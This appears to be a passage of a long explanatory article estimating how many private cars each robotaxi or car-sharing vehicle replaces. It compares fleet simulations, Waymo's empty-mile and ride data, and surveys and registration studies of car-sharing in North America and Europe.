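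The 2.8% does not include the minibuses. At the busiest time the city would need about 4,000 of them alongside nearly 6,000 taxis. Counting both, each vehicle would replace about 20 cars, which is still double the well-known figure of about ten. When the forum modelled a system without minibuses, the taxis needed came to 4.8% of the present car fleet, or one for every 21 cars.

For the follow-up, the forum assumed human drivers working shifts of four and eight hours instead of automated driving. The gain comes partly from putting more people in each vehicle, with an average of two passengers in a taxi, 4.2 in a small minibus and 11.4 in a large one. The rules for choosing a mode of travel also move about a third of current car trips to walking, the metro or trains. The 36 therefore mostly reflects the effect of buses, trains and shared seats, rather than what robotaxis can do.

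When the forum looked at partial adoption again, it used "fleet" in a different sense. In one version, each car owner can drive on two days of the working week and has to use shared transport on the other three. The forum counts this as 40% of private cars plus a small fleet of taxis, and traffic at the busiest hour falls by 13%. But 40% is the share of private cars in use on a given day. Every owner still has a car and has no obvious reason to sell it, since they need it two days a week. A reader who took "40%" as a statement about ownership would wrongly conclude that 60% of the cars had gone.

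### The same question in other cities

Other teams have applied similar methods elsewhere. Lawrence Burns and colleagues at Columbia University, whose 2013 work the forum reviewed in its first Lisbon study, estimated that 15% of the present number of cars would be enough for the 120,000 residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, who travel less than 70 miles a day, so each shared car would replace about 6.7 cars. According to *Enhanced Mobility with Connectivity and Automation*, a review of research on shared fleets by Zhao and Malikopoulos (2019), Kevin Spieser and colleagues calculated in 2014 that Singapore could replace all its passenger vehicles with a shared fleet about a third as large, a ratio of only three. Singapore charges drivers heavily for the right to own a car, so the people who do own one may use it more than Americans use theirs, which would make each car harder to replace.

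Two simulations from 2016 produced estimates near ten. Joschka Bischoff and Michal Maciejewski simulated replacing all car trips within Berlin with driverless taxi trips and found that 100,000 taxis would be enough, each serving the demand of ten private cars. Patrick Bösch and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated that the car fleet of the Zurich region could shrink by up to 90% if a large enough share of drivers switched and accepted waits of up to ten minutes.

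Electric cars lower the ratio when charging keeps them off the road. In 2016, Donna Chen and colleagues simulated electric fleets in a gridded region modelled on Austin. Each car replaced 3.7 private ones with an 80-mile range and slow charging, and 6.8 with a 200-mile range and fast charging. The forum's first Lisbon study found that an electric fleet would need to be only 2% larger, but it assumed half-hour charging and short trips within one compact city.

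| Simulation | Trips the shared cars take over | Do strangers share rides? | Private cars per shared car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, 2013 | All trips by residents who travel under 70 miles a day | No | 6.7 |
| Invented city, 2014 | About 3.5% of car trips, none over 15 miles | No | 11.8 (8 or 9 with Seattle's car use) |
| Singapore, 2014 | All private car trips | No | 3 |
| Austin, 2015 | 1.3% of the region's trips, all within a central area | No | 9.3 |
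| Lisbon, 2015 | All car and bus trips in the city | Yes, with a metro | 9.6 (5.8 if only residents' cars count) |
| Lisbon, 2015 | All car, bus and metro trips in the city | No | 4.4 (2.7 if only residents' cars count) |
| Texas region, electric cars, 2016 | About a tenth of trips | No | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Berlin, 2016 | All car trips within the city | No | 10 |
| Zurich region, 2016 | A large share of car trips | No | Up to 10 |
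| Lisbon, 2016 | All car and bus trips in the city | Yes, with minibuses and a metro | 36 (about 20 counting minibuses) |

The ratios run from under three to 36, and perhaps half of them are close to ten. The agreement among that half is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers all assume that people will make the same trips as now, at the same times, and will use the fleet for all of them. If private cars make about three trips a day, any fleet whose cars each make 30 will produce a ratio of ten, whatever the city. The teams also borrow methods from each other. For example, Kumakoshi, Hanabusa and Oguchi (2021), in *Impacts of shared autonomous vehicles*, used Fagnant and Kockelman's formula to reposition empty cars when they simulated the replacement of every private car on the main island of Okinawa.

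Kumakoshi and colleagues thought complete replacement might not be realistic but was worth studying as an upper limit on what shared cars could do. They also warned that many earlier simulations had been too optimistic because they did not account for the extra cars slowing traffic. If empty robotaxis slow traffic, each trip takes longer and the fleet has to grow.

### Letting the travellers choose

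A more realistic simulation would let people choose not to use the service. In *Shared Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Service Design*, Vosooghi, Puchinger and colleagues (2019) built one for the area around Rouen in northern France. They noted that the Zurich model and Fagnant and Kockelman's model both set demand in advance, and that the Berlin model included only one way of travelling.

Each simulated resident of Rouen starts with a plan for the day, such as driving to work at eight and to the shops at five. The program runs everybody's plans at once on the same roads and scores each plan, taking into account lateness and the time and cost of travel. Some residents try a different route or mode of transport on the next run and keep the changes that raise their score. After many runs, the choices settle. More people use the service when the operator adds cars, because waits are shorter,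 and some stop using it when the fare rises.

The Texas models start with a set of trips and find how many cars are needed to carry them. In the Rouen model, the number of cars also affects how many trips there are to carry, so the results could include both a small fleet that few people use and a large one that many use. Residents in this kind of model still choose only how to make the day's trips. They don't decide whether to sell their cars, which is a decision over years and involves costs that don't appear in a single day. In their review of the same year, Zhao and Malikopoulos judged that research had not yet fully accounted for how travel behaviour might change once self-driving cars mixed with ordinary traffic.

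*To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, November 2026) does model the decision to own a car. It considers households that own cars able to drive without supervision and can rent them out as taxis when they don't need them. Tesla has said it wants to let its customers do this. Waymo instead runs its own fleet, but both businesses raise the same question about ownership.

People in the model differ in how much of the day they need a car, and each compares owning one with using shared cars. An owner pays for the car and always has the right to use it. The owner can also offer it for rides during idle hours and earn the fare minus the platform's commission, but it may be out with a customer when the owner wants it back. A non-owner pays fares, waits for pickups, and may find no car free. When more owners offer their cars, waits get shorter and living without a car gets easier. But if fewer people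 own cars, there are fewer to share, and waits get longer again. Li and Zardini look for the point at which nobody wants to switch.

Rental income lowers the real cost of a car, so some people buy one who otherwise wouldn't, and a few may buy one purely to rent it out. Good shared service has the opposite effect, because it lets people who would have bought a car manage without one. Using American data on travel and car costs, Li and Zardini found that sharing could raise or lower the number of cars people own, depending on how many people lived in the area, what the self-driving cars cost and how the platform ran its service.

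## How do rush hours, empty driving and low density change the ratio?

A shared car can do the work of several private ones only if their owners travel at different times. At half past five on a weekday, many owners are driving at once, and unless strangers share rides, each needs a separate car. Rush hour therefore limits the replacement ratio, and better software can't remove that limit.

### The rush-hour limit

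Suppose a robotaxi service takes over every trip that 1,000 private cars now make, and 100 of those cars are moving at the busiest moment of the day. If people keep travelling at the same times, the service needs at least 100 robotaxis, so each one replaces at most ten private cars. The limit is 1 divided by the share of the replaced cars that are moving at the busiest moment.

Fagnant and Kockelman quoted the share of newer cars in use at once as 12% nationally and 16% in Seattle, which gives limits of 8.3 and about 6 cars replaced per taxi. For household cars of any age, the national share was 10%, which gives a limit of 10.

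These limits depend on which cars the service replaces, and those may not be typical. A retired couple's car that stays at home through rush hour adds nothing to peak demand, so if the service replaced only cars like that, each taxi could replace more than ten. If it replaced commuters' cars, and a third of them were on the road at half past five, each taxi could replace at most three.

A real fleet will fall short of the limit because some of its cars will be empty at the peak, on the way to a pickup or in the wrong part of town. Multiplying the limit by the share of robotaxis carrying passengers at the peak gives a more realistic figure.

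| Private cars moving at the peak | All robotaxis carrying passengers | 80% carrying passengers | 60% carrying passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 12% | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 16% | 6.3 | 5 | 3.8 |

Fagnant and Kockelman's simulated fleet came very close to the first column. Just after 5 p.m., 96.8% of its cars had a passenger, and only about 19 of the 1,688 were standing still. Commuting makes this hard to achieve in practice, because when a robotaxi takes someone home to a suburb at 6 p.m., there is often nobody there who wants to go the other way.

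### How the simulated city got past ten

In Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation, each shared car replaced 11.8 private cars, although the ratio should be at most 9.7 if 10% of private cars are moving at the peak and 96.8% of shared cars are occupied. About 1,634 shared cars were carrying passengers at the busiest moment, which is 8.2% of the 19,850 private cars replaced. The replaced cars were therefore less busy at rush hour than the average American car.

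The most likely reason is that the model included no trips longer than 15 miles. Its trips averaged 5.43 miles, so at 3.05 trips a day each replaced car would cover about 6,000 miles a year, a little over half of what a typical private car covers. The calculation therefore treats these short trips as all of the owners' driving.

Long trips also keep cars on the road longer, so they make up a larger share of the cars moving at half past five than of the day's trips. In the later study of Austin, 16% of trips left the service area. If the missing trips were that common and took twice as long as the others, they would account for about 28% of the cars moving at any moment. Leaving out 18% of moving cars would be enough to explain the excess. Fagnant and Kockelman didn't test this, and other details of the model matter too. For example, its rush-hour traffic moves at only 21 miles an hour, which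 has the opposite effect because each short trip lasts longer.

They did test sharper peaks by rerunning the model with Seattle's daily travel pattern. The fleet had to grow from 1,688 cars to 2,134 to carry the same number of trips, and the ratio fell to about nine. That run still left out the long trips.

All of these figures describe an average day. Fagnant and Kockelman noted that an operator might want enough cars for its busiest days, such as Fridays in August, and many of those cars would be little used on most other days.

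### Will operators buy enough cars for rush hour?

In a June 2026 paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, Truslow and Higgins argue that robotaxi companies won't run enough cars to meet peak demand. A company pays for its cars whether or not they are busy, and a fleet that large would be partly idle the rest of the time. Uber and Lyft don't have this problem because drivers bring their own cars and come out when fares rise. Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis to supply a steady base of rides while human drivers cover the peaks. Lyft, which would benefit from that arrangement, paid for the research, though the Eno Center says it kept editorial control.

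A commenter on the newsletter Changing Lanes argued the opposite. If cars wear out from mileage, a company that buys extra cars for rush hour spreads the same wear over more of them and replaces each one later. The main extra costs would be parking and having money tied up for longer.

That argument works only for ordinary rush hours. Suppose a robotaxi costs $100,000 and the company borrows at 8%. An extra car costs up to $8,000 a year in interest, or $22 a day, which one or two rush-hour fares might cover. A car the company needs on only 20 days a year would have to earn $400 on each of them. Operators may therefore buy enough cars for a normal Tuesday evening but far too few for New Year's Eve.

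The newsletter's author agreed that companies would want fleets large enough for peak demand but expected politics to stop them. Spare robotaxis would cruise around at quiet times to shorten waits, other drivers would complain about the traffic, and cities would cap the number of vehicles, as many once capped taxi licences. Neither side has much evidence yet, since no company has tried to carry a whole city's commuters.

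If the fleet is too small for the peak, some combination of four things has to happen.

Human drivers can make up for a shortage of robotaxis at rush hour. Suppose a service replaces all the driving of 10,000 private cars, 1,000 of which used to be moving at the peak. If it runs 600 robotaxis and 400 human drivers join them at rush hour, the operator could claim that each robotaxi replaces nearly 17 private cars. But the drivers bring 400 cars, so the town still needs 1,000 vehicles for those trips, and the ratio is ten private cars per vehicle.

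Truslow and Higgins found that Waymo's prices in San Francisco rose more than Uber's or Lyft's between seven and nine in the morning and between four and six in the afternoon. Higher fares can't put more robotaxis on the road, so they mostly determine who gets the existing ones. They fall hardest on commuters, who would pay them twice a day and are also the people most likely to need their own car. Cheap rides at eleven in the morning could attract many trips without persuading many commuters to sell their cars.

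A fleet can be smaller if passengers wait longer. In Fagnant and Kockelman's model, 1.1% of travellers waited five minutes or more with 1,600 cars, 3.8% with 1,500, and nearly 12% with 1,400. These figures cover the whole day, so the shares would have been higher among commuters. In Austin, where passengers order Waymos through Uber, Waymo riders waited about 30% longer than riders with human drivers in February 2026, according to Truslow and Higgins.

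Some people don't get a ride at all. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in the state, that it fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. One failed request in 22 may be tolerable for a night out, but someone who relied on Waymo for two rides every working day would fail to get one about twice a month. The figure probably understates the problem, because people who see a long wait may close the app without making a request.

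### Thinly spread passengers

Low density lowers the ratio because passengers need a free car nearby even where there are few passengers. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one, in miles, is 1 divided by twice the square root of the number of free cars per square mile. That is a quarter of a mile with four free cars per square mile and half a mile with one.

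If an operator keeps one free robotaxi per square mile across ten square miles, even at the peak, it needs ten free cars however many private cars it replaces. If it replaces 1,000 private cars and a tenth of them would be moving, it also needs 100 busy robotaxis, so each robotaxi replaces 9.1 private cars. If it replaces only 100 private cars, it needs ten busy robotaxis as well as the ten free ones, and the ratio drops to five. With 20 private cars, the ratio is 1.7. The operator could keep fewer free cars in emptier places, but then passengers would wait longer and have more reason to keep their own cars.

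Fagnant and Kockelman found a much smaller effect. With a quarter of the trips, each shared car made 31.7 trips a day instead of 35.9, which lowers the ratio from 11.8 to 10.4. Average waits rose from 18 seconds to 55. But even that version had more than 4 cars per square mile, and the original had about 17. Bloomberg's counts, as Herger reported them in September, imply at least 7.5 Waymos per square mile in Los Angeles, 3.6 in the San Francisco area and 1.4 in Phoenix. Waymo's service area was larger in Phoenix than in the Bay Area, but it had fewer than half as many cars there.

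Operators can avoid areas with little demand by limiting where they offer service. In Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation, each car made 40.3 trips a day when they cut the service area by 44%, dropping the outskirts, and 33.7 when they enlarged it by 56%. They warned that the smaller area also shuts out people in the centre who want to travel beyond the boundary. A smaller service area can therefore raise the simulated ratio while giving residents more reason to keep a car.

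Charging and cleaning lower the ratio mainly if they take cars off the road at the peak. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed petrol cars that stopped for ten minutes to refuel and get a quick clean, with anything more serious left until night. Their cars drove about 197 miles a day and could go roughly 400 between stops, so each lost only about five minutes a day. An electric robotaxi loses more time, but an operator with enough chargers can charge its cars in the quiet hours around midday and overnight. If a tenth of the fleet were charging at 5:30 pm, the ratio would fall by about a tenth. Taking a car out of service at that time to clean it after a passenger has been sick has the same effect on a smaller scale.

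### Nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty

Waymo reports its California mileage to the CPUC in three parts: waiting or repositioning, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. Companies can ask to keep parts of their reports confidential, under rules in the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Waymo redacts a lot, but its monthly mileage is mostly public.

Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (*Transport Findings*, May 2026) analyses these totals from August 2023 to December 2025, covering 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips. It found that cars had a passenger for about 54% of the distance. The share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025, which left 43–45% of miles empty. By the end of 2025, cars were waiting about 18 minutes between passengers.

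Matthew Raifman reached a similar figure for the newsletter *The Driverless Digest*. According to the summary in The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*, the empty share fell from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025. ("Deadheading" means driving empty.) Monthly figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut give the same percentages, and show that cars drove two thirds of their empty miles in September 2025 before they had a passenger to collect and one third on the way to a pickup.

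More riders should shorten the drive to each pickup, and Abdelhalim found that this part of empty driving had slowly declined. The miles cars drive while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. They depend partly on how many cars the company puts on the road and where it lets them park, so growth alone may not reduce them.

Waymo's 2026 figures fit that explanation. The empty share was about 41% from April to June and rose to the 47.9% that Hubbard reported for July to September. Between those quarters, rides fell from 4.22 million to 4.08 million while total mileage rose roughly 18%. The most likely cause is that Waymo added cars faster than it found passengers, but some of the spring figures omit redacted filings, which could exaggerate the jump.

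| Service | Share of miles with no passenger |
|---|---|
| Fagnant and Kockelman's simulated city | 10% |
| Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York | 33% |
| Human-driven ride-hailing, estimate that Abdelhalim cites | Over 40% |
| Waymo in California, January 2024 | 51.5% |
| Waymo in California, September 2025 | 44.3% |
| Waymo in California, April–June 2026 | 41% |
| Waymo in California, July–September 2026 | 47.9% |

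The New York figure comes from a report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Streetsblog. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026), they calculated 0.49 empty miles for every passenger mile in New York and 0.71 for Waymo in California. At those rates, robotaxis would drive about 15% farther in total to carry people the same distance. New York is denser than anywhere Waymo operates in California, which probably makes the human drivers look better by comparison. Against the estimate of over 40%, Waymo looks about as wasteful as they are. Even that would disappoint people who expected a computer-managed fleet to do much better.

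### What empty miles do to traffic

A person who drives ten miles in their own car adds ten miles to traffic. If they take a robotaxi and 47.9% of its miles are empty, the same trip adds about 19 miles. At the simulated city's rate of empty driving, it would add 11. Switching from Uber to a robotaxi changes the total much less, because Ubers also drive some of their miles empty. The replacement ratio depends on car owners switching, and moving their trips to robotaxis adds the most traffic.

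Some of the empty driving may happen outside rush hour, but the monthly totals don't show when it occurs. Parking between trips would also reduce it. The Hunter College team estimated that Waymo's California cars spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and that if its New York cars could park for only 25% of theirs, they would drive another 62,000 miles a day. Waymo told Streetsblog that it also wants more kerb space for its cars, and said its national fleet was then a little over 3,500 vehicles, compared with more than 100,000 for-hire drivers in New York alone.

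Extra traffic would lower the ratio too. When Fagnant and Kockelman cut rush-hour speeds by three miles an hour and made the rush hours longer, the fleet needed 11% more cars and the ratio fell from 11.8 to 10.6.

### Eighteen rides a day

Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides, spread over the 4,000 cars that DiMauro reported in October, come to about 18 a day for each car, or 16 if all 4,488 recalled vehicles are counted. Eighteen is half the 36 daily trips in Fagnant and Kockelman's model. Dividing 18 by a private car's 3.05 daily trips, as they did with their figure, gives 5.9 private cars per robotaxi.

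Rides per car vary widely between cities. The figures Truslow and Higgins collected for mid-2025 work out to about 18 rides a day per car in San Francisco, 17 in Los Angeles, 23 in Phoenix and 36 in Austin. Austin's figure matches the simulation exactly, but this is a coincidence, and the figure rests on a rough count of 100 cars. Still, a small fleet that gets its passengers from Uber's app should be busy, because Uber can offer it rides all day and leave the overflow to human drivers. Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles could work around the clock, but they carried only about as many parties a day as California's Uber and Lyft drivers did in 2019 and 2020, when those drivers averaged 15 to 17 trips in four or five hours of work.

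Counting miles instead of trips makes the calculated ratio smaller. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles, while a private car that makes about three trips a day and covers 11,000 miles a year averages nearly ten miles a trip. Each Waymo car in California carries passengers for roughly 33,000 miles a year, which equals the annual driving of three private cars, whereas counting trips gives a ratio of six.

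Both figures estimate how much private driving a robotaxi's work would equal if all of its passengers had otherwise driven themselves and each had handed over all of their driving. Neither counts cars that people gave up. Waymo's total includes rides by tourists and by residents who used to take the bus or an Uber. A car owner who takes a Waymo home from the pub on Fridays adds about 50 rides a year but keeps their car.

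The calculated ratio can also change even if car ownership stays the same. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars, it will have to sell 2.5 million rides a week to keep each car at 18 rides a day. If it sells only half that many, the calculated ratio will drop from about six to three.

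## Did car-sharing lead people to own fewer cars?

Car-sharing probably did lead some households to own fewer cars, but by much less than the best-known ratios of private cars replaced per shared car suggest. Companies in Europe and North America have for decades offered car-sharing, the short-term rental of cars that customers drive themselves. Researchers can therefore ask members what they did with their own cars, instead of assuming it as they must in a simulation.

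Most car-sharing services are either *station-based* or *free-floating*. Customers of a station-based service collect the car from a fixed parking space and usually have to return it there. Customers of a free-floating service take any of the company's cars from the street and leave it anywhere within a zone. The evidence that car-sharing replaces private cars is considerably better for station-based services.

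### Building a ratio from a survey

Excluding avoided purchases lowered the Alderby survey ratio from five to two. Inactive members can also distort a ratio. Suppose a car-sharing club has 100 cars and 5,000 members, all from different households, and 500 of them answer a survey. They report selling 50 cars and avoiding 75 purchases. Multiplying by ten to cover all the members gives an estimate of 1,250 private cars replaced by 100 shared ones, a survey ratio of 12.5.

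Suppose 2,000 of the members joined for a free trial, never used the club's cars again, and ignored the survey. All 500 answers then came from people who use the club. If the 2,000 changed nothing about their own cars, the researcher should multiply by six instead of ten.

| | Scaled to all 5,000 members | Scaled to the 3,000 active members |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold plus avoided purchases | 12.5 | 7.5 |
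| Cars sold only | 5 | 3 |

The same 500 honest answers can therefore support any of four ratios between 3 and 12.5.

The replacement ratio is the average number of private cars each member gives up or doesn't buy, multiplied by the number of members per shared car. If a club with 100 cars bought another 100, its ratio would halve even if no household changed its behaviour. If the club instead signed up more members without buying cars, its ratio would rise, as long as the new members behaved like the existing ones.

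### Nine to thirteen cars in North America

Martin, Shaheen and Lidicker (2010), in *Carsharing's Impact on Household Vehicle Holdings*, surveyed members of Zipcar and ten other organisations in the United States and Canada in late 2008. They kept 6,281 of the 9,635 completed surveys, leaving out students, business users and anyone who said that moving home or changing jobs had affected their driving at least as much as car-sharing had.

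Respondents listed the cars their household had before they joined and at the time of the survey. The total fell from 2,968 to 1,507, or from 0.47 cars per household to 0.24. About 62% of the households had no car when they joined. Most of the drop came from households that had one car when they joined, and about two thirds of those ended up with none.

The survey also asked whether respondents would buy a car if car-sharing did not exist, with five possible answers from "definitely not" to "definitely". Unless the household had already given up a car, Martin and colleagues counted "maybe" as one avoided purchase, the same as "probably" or "definitely". The respondents counted this way made up 25% of the sample.

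They then scaled the results up to the whole North American industry:

- 378,000 members, less students and business users = about 347,000 members
- 347,000 members, some of whom live together = about 314,000 households
- 314,000 households × 0.233 = about 73,000 cars given up
- 314,000 households × 0.25 = about 79,000 avoided purchases
- 152,000 cars ÷ 9,818 shared cars = 15.5

This ratio assumes that every member uses the service. About 8% of survey respondents said they were inactive, but inactive members are less likely to answer surveys, so Martin and colleagues guessed that the true share was between 15% and 40%. That lowered the ratio to between 9 and 13. If the purchases that members avoided are not counted, it is between 4 and 6.

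The survey had no comparison group, so the researchers attributed the whole fall in car ownership to car-sharing, except in the cases they removed. But American petrol had passed $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008, and the financial crisis was under way when the survey closed in November. Some of these households would surely have cut back on cars even without car-sharing.

The cars members gave up were also old, with a median age of 11 years. About 8% of respondents said their car had stopped working and they had joined car-sharing instead of replacing it. That is roughly 500 households, and if each lost one car, they account for about a third of the net fall. Those cars belong in the ratio only if their owners would otherwise have replaced them.

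Earlier surveys of single cities had the same weakness, and they also relied heavily on avoided purchases. Martin and colleagues list a 55-car trial in San Francisco in the 1980s, in which 17% of members sold a car and 43% postponed buying one. They also list a service in Portland, where 26% of members sold a car and 53% avoided buying one. A survey in Philadelphia produced an estimate of 23 private cars replaced per shared car.

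### A similar ratio for car2go

Martin and Shaheen (2016), in *Impacts of car2go on Vehicle Ownership, Modal Shift, Vehicle Miles Traveled*, studied car2go, a free-floating service then owned by the carmaker Daimler. They surveyed its members in five cities in 2014 and 2015, and used 6,167 of the 9,497 completed responses to estimate the effect on car ownership.

Their questions were stricter than in 2010. They counted a car as given up only if the respondent said car2go was a reason for getting rid of it and the household's list of cars had changed. For avoided purchases, they asked whether people would buy a car if car2go disappeared, and counted at most one per household. They also used the company's trip records to give less weight to frequent users, who are more likely to fill in a survey.

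Only 2–5% of members had sold a car because of car2go, while another 7–10% had avoided buying one.

| City | Cars sold per car2go | Avoided purchases per car2go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| San Diego | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Seattle | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Vancouver | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 3 | 4 or 5 | 7 or 8 |

Martin and Shaheen estimated that car2go had reduced the number of privately owned cars across the five cities by about 28,000 in 2015. Nearly 22,000 of those were cars that people would otherwise have bought. Without these avoided purchases, the estimate falls from 7–11 cars replaced per car2go vehicle to 1–3.

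The estimates of how many private cars each shared car replaced are similar to those from 2010, but car2go members gave up far fewer cars per person. Every 100 active households in the 2010 study had sold or avoided buying about 48 cars, while every 100 car2go members had sold or avoided buying 11 or 12. The estimates are similar because many more people shared each car. North America's one-way services, mostly free-floating, had about 74 members per car in 2015, compared with 38 or 39 across the whole industry in 2009.

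Martin and Shaheen say they could not afford a control group. They also describe the percentages as shares of active members, meaning people who used car2go more than once a month, but applied them to the average membership. If that membership included many inactive people who had changed nothing, the ratios are too high.

*Does Car-Sharing Reduce Car Ownership?* (Kolleck, 2021) describes a commissioned survey of the same company's effect in Germany, which found that each car2go replaced only 0.3 to 0.8 private cars. The survey used repeated interviews with people in Cologne, Frankfurt and Stuttgart and controlled for differences such as age and trouble with parking. By its estimate, car2go increased the total number of cars in those cities, since each car2go added one car and removed less than one. The differences between German cities and Calgary or Seattle are probably too small to explain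 a tenfold gap.

*Thanks to car sharing, 6 out of 10 users have given up*, a survey by the regional transport authority Brussels Mobility, covers nearly 2,200 users of the station-based service Cambio and the free-floating service Poppy but has no comparison group. Almost 60% of Cambio users and 40% of Poppy users had fewer cars in their household than when they joined. According to The Brussels Times' *Brussels residents increasingly switching to car sharing*, 63% of Cambio users and 70% of Poppy users would buy a car if the services did not exist. Adding the two percentages for each service would count some cars twice, because many people who sold a car would also buy another without the service. For Cambio, the sum exceeds 100%.

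### Members who already owned fewer cars

People who join a car-sharing service tend to own fewer cars than their neighbours, but this is partly because people with fewer cars are more likely to join, as with Alderby's robotaxi riders. *Comparing carsharing users' characteristics, travel behavior, and car ownership* (Czarnetzki, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure this self-selection. In Melbourne, Jain and colleagues found that members got rid of some cars after joining, but substantially more in the year before they joined. In Copenhagen, Haustein found that a free-floating service had no substantial effect once she allowed for people who already intended to give up their car.

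Researchers often use statistical matching to account for differences between car-sharing members and non-members, but it can miss some of them. Mishra, Clewlow and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of carsharing on vehicle holdings and travel behavior*, compared members in the San Francisco Bay Area with non-members who had similar characteristics, and found that members still owned substantially fewer cars. However, people matched on age, income and neighborhood can still differ in whether they had already decided to live without a car. The survey recorded each household only once, so it could not show whether that decision or the membership came first.

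In *Addressing the joint occurrence of self-selection and simultaneity biases*, Mishra, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2019) therefore estimated together how car ownership influenced who joined and how membership influenced the number of cars people owned later. Czarnetzki reports that only about 17% of the difference in ownership was an effect of car-sharing. Mishra and colleagues called this a ballpark estimate that could not replace an experiment or a survey that follows the same people over time.

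Kolleck cites another study that used the same California survey and found that car-sharing users owned 0.27 fewer cars each than other people. If car-sharing caused all of that difference, a shared car with 40 members would replace about eleven private cars. If car-sharing caused only about 17% of it, the shared car would replace just under two.

In *Measuring the travel behaviour impact of free-floating car-sharing* (2016), Becker, Ciari and Axhausen followed people over time. A free-floating service opened in Basel, Switzerland, in August 2014. The researchers surveyed its members and a random sample of local driving licence holders that autumn, then surveyed both groups again a year later. Their analysis drew on 366 members and 447 others.

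Over a year, car ownership fell from 0.27 to 0.24 cars per household among members and from 0.84 to 0.83 in the random sample. Both changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance. After adjusting for income, location and whether people had a national public transport pass, the researchers found that members had reduced their ownership by 0.08 cars per household relative to everyone else, but the evidence for this was fairly weak.

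The researchers also asked people in the first survey whether they planned to buy or sell a car. Members ended up owning 0.13 fewer cars on average than they had planned, and this result was statistically stronger. The comparison partly captures avoided purchases, and it is better evidence than asking people afterwards, because members stated their plans before they knew how the year would go. Plans often fall through for other reasons, but that could happen in the comparison group too.

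After a year, the adjusted gap between members and non-members was 0.61 cars per household, but only 0.08 of that (13%) had opened up during the year. Measured against people's plans, the figure was 0.13 (22%). The Californian estimate of 17% lies between the two, which is reassuring given how different the methods were. The first Basel survey took place shortly after the launch, so it would have missed any cars sold in the first few weeks.

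In the journal version, *Measuring the car ownership impact of free-floating car-sharing* (2018), the same team estimated that car-sharing reduced car ownership by 6%. Kolleck calculates that this amounts to 0.7 fewer private cars per shared car, based on the actual numbers of members and cars, or 2.4 fewer if there were 40 members per shared car.

The Swiss car-sharing company Mobility also reports its highest ratio in Basel. Mobility (2025) announced that each of its cars replaced 23 private ones there and 18 across the country, and its *This is why car sharing is good for the environment* gives 9.5 for rural areas. Consultants surveyed thousands of its users, and one consultant explained that the results reflect the users' "own assessment" of how many cars they would have without Mobility. Because Mobility's service is station-based, it could well replace more cars than the free-floating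 one did.

Much of the difference may come from how many customers Mobility has per car. Kolleck describes an earlier Basel survey in which 19% of station-based users said they would buy a car if the service did not exist, and converts this to a ratio of 7.6 by assuming 40 members per car. Mobility has 277,000 customers and just over 3,000 cars, or roughly 90 customers per car. With 90, the same 19% gives a ratio of about 17, close to the 18 Mobility announced.

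### What happened when people joined or left

Shahram and Diana (2023), in *On the asymmetric relationship between car sharing membership and car ownership levels*, used a German survey that follows the same households for up to three years. It covers the general public and doesn't select people for their interest in car-sharing. About 65% of households with a car-sharing member had no car, compared with a little over 20% of similar households without a member.

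The survey recorded 37 people joining a car-sharing service. In the same year, five of their households reduced the number of cars they owned, and one added a car. After weighting the sample to represent Germany, Shahram and Diana estimated 0.086 fewer cars for each household that joined, which is close to the Basel figure. With 40 households per shared car, either figure would mean that each shared car replaced about three private cars. But five households is a very small number, and because they joined and cut their cars in the same year, the data cannot show which came first.

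The people who left offer a rough check on avoided purchases. If most members would otherwise own a car, many should buy one when they leave. Only three of the 33 who left lived in households that added a car. But people who leave by choice may be those who no longer need a car at all, so this doesn't prove that car-sharing prevented no purchases. A service that shut down would be a better test, because its members would have no choice about leaving. Car2go's successor closed its last North American operations in February 2020, but the pandemic arrived within weeks and would have distorted any comparison.

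The effects of car-sharing may also fade. Robert Cervero and colleagues surveyed members of a station-based service in San Francisco and a comparison group of non-members several times after it opened in 2001. Kolleck calculated that each shared car had replaced seven to ten private cars after two years but only about five after four. Becker and colleagues point out that the people in the comparison group had also selected themselves, which probably biased the results.

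Even a careful survey's estimate depends on how much of the decision to give up a car must be due to car-sharing for that car to count. In Ulm, where free-floating car-sharing began, Jörg Firnkorn and Martin Müller asked members how far the service had caused them to give up a car. When they counted only members who gave it most of the credit, they found that each shared car replaced two to four private cars. When they also counted members who gave it some of the credit, the figure was five to ten.

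### Looking for the effect in car registrations

Kolleck compared the number of shared cars with the number of cars registered to private individuals in 35 large German cities in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2017, without using surveys. The analysis measures changes within each city between those years, so lasting differences between cities, such as how much parking they have, don't affect the results. It also controls for factors such as population density and commuting.

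Kolleck found that each additional station-based shared car was associated with about nine fewer private cars. Free-floating cars had no reliable effect. They seemed to reduce ownership at first, but this apparent effect disappeared once Kolleck added controls, probably because free-floating companies set up in big cities where private car ownership was already falling.

The result for station-based services is the best evidence that the high survey ratios might be roughly right, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but it is far from proof. The average city had 168 station-based cars in 2017, so a reduction of nine private cars for each would come to about 1,500, less than 1% of the private cars in a typical city in the sample. Companies may also add shared cars where people are already giving up their own, and Kolleck warns that the analysis can't rule this out. It's also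 unclear what accounts for the drop in private cars, since new registrations fell by only about 1.5 for each station-based car and used-car sales showed no clear change.

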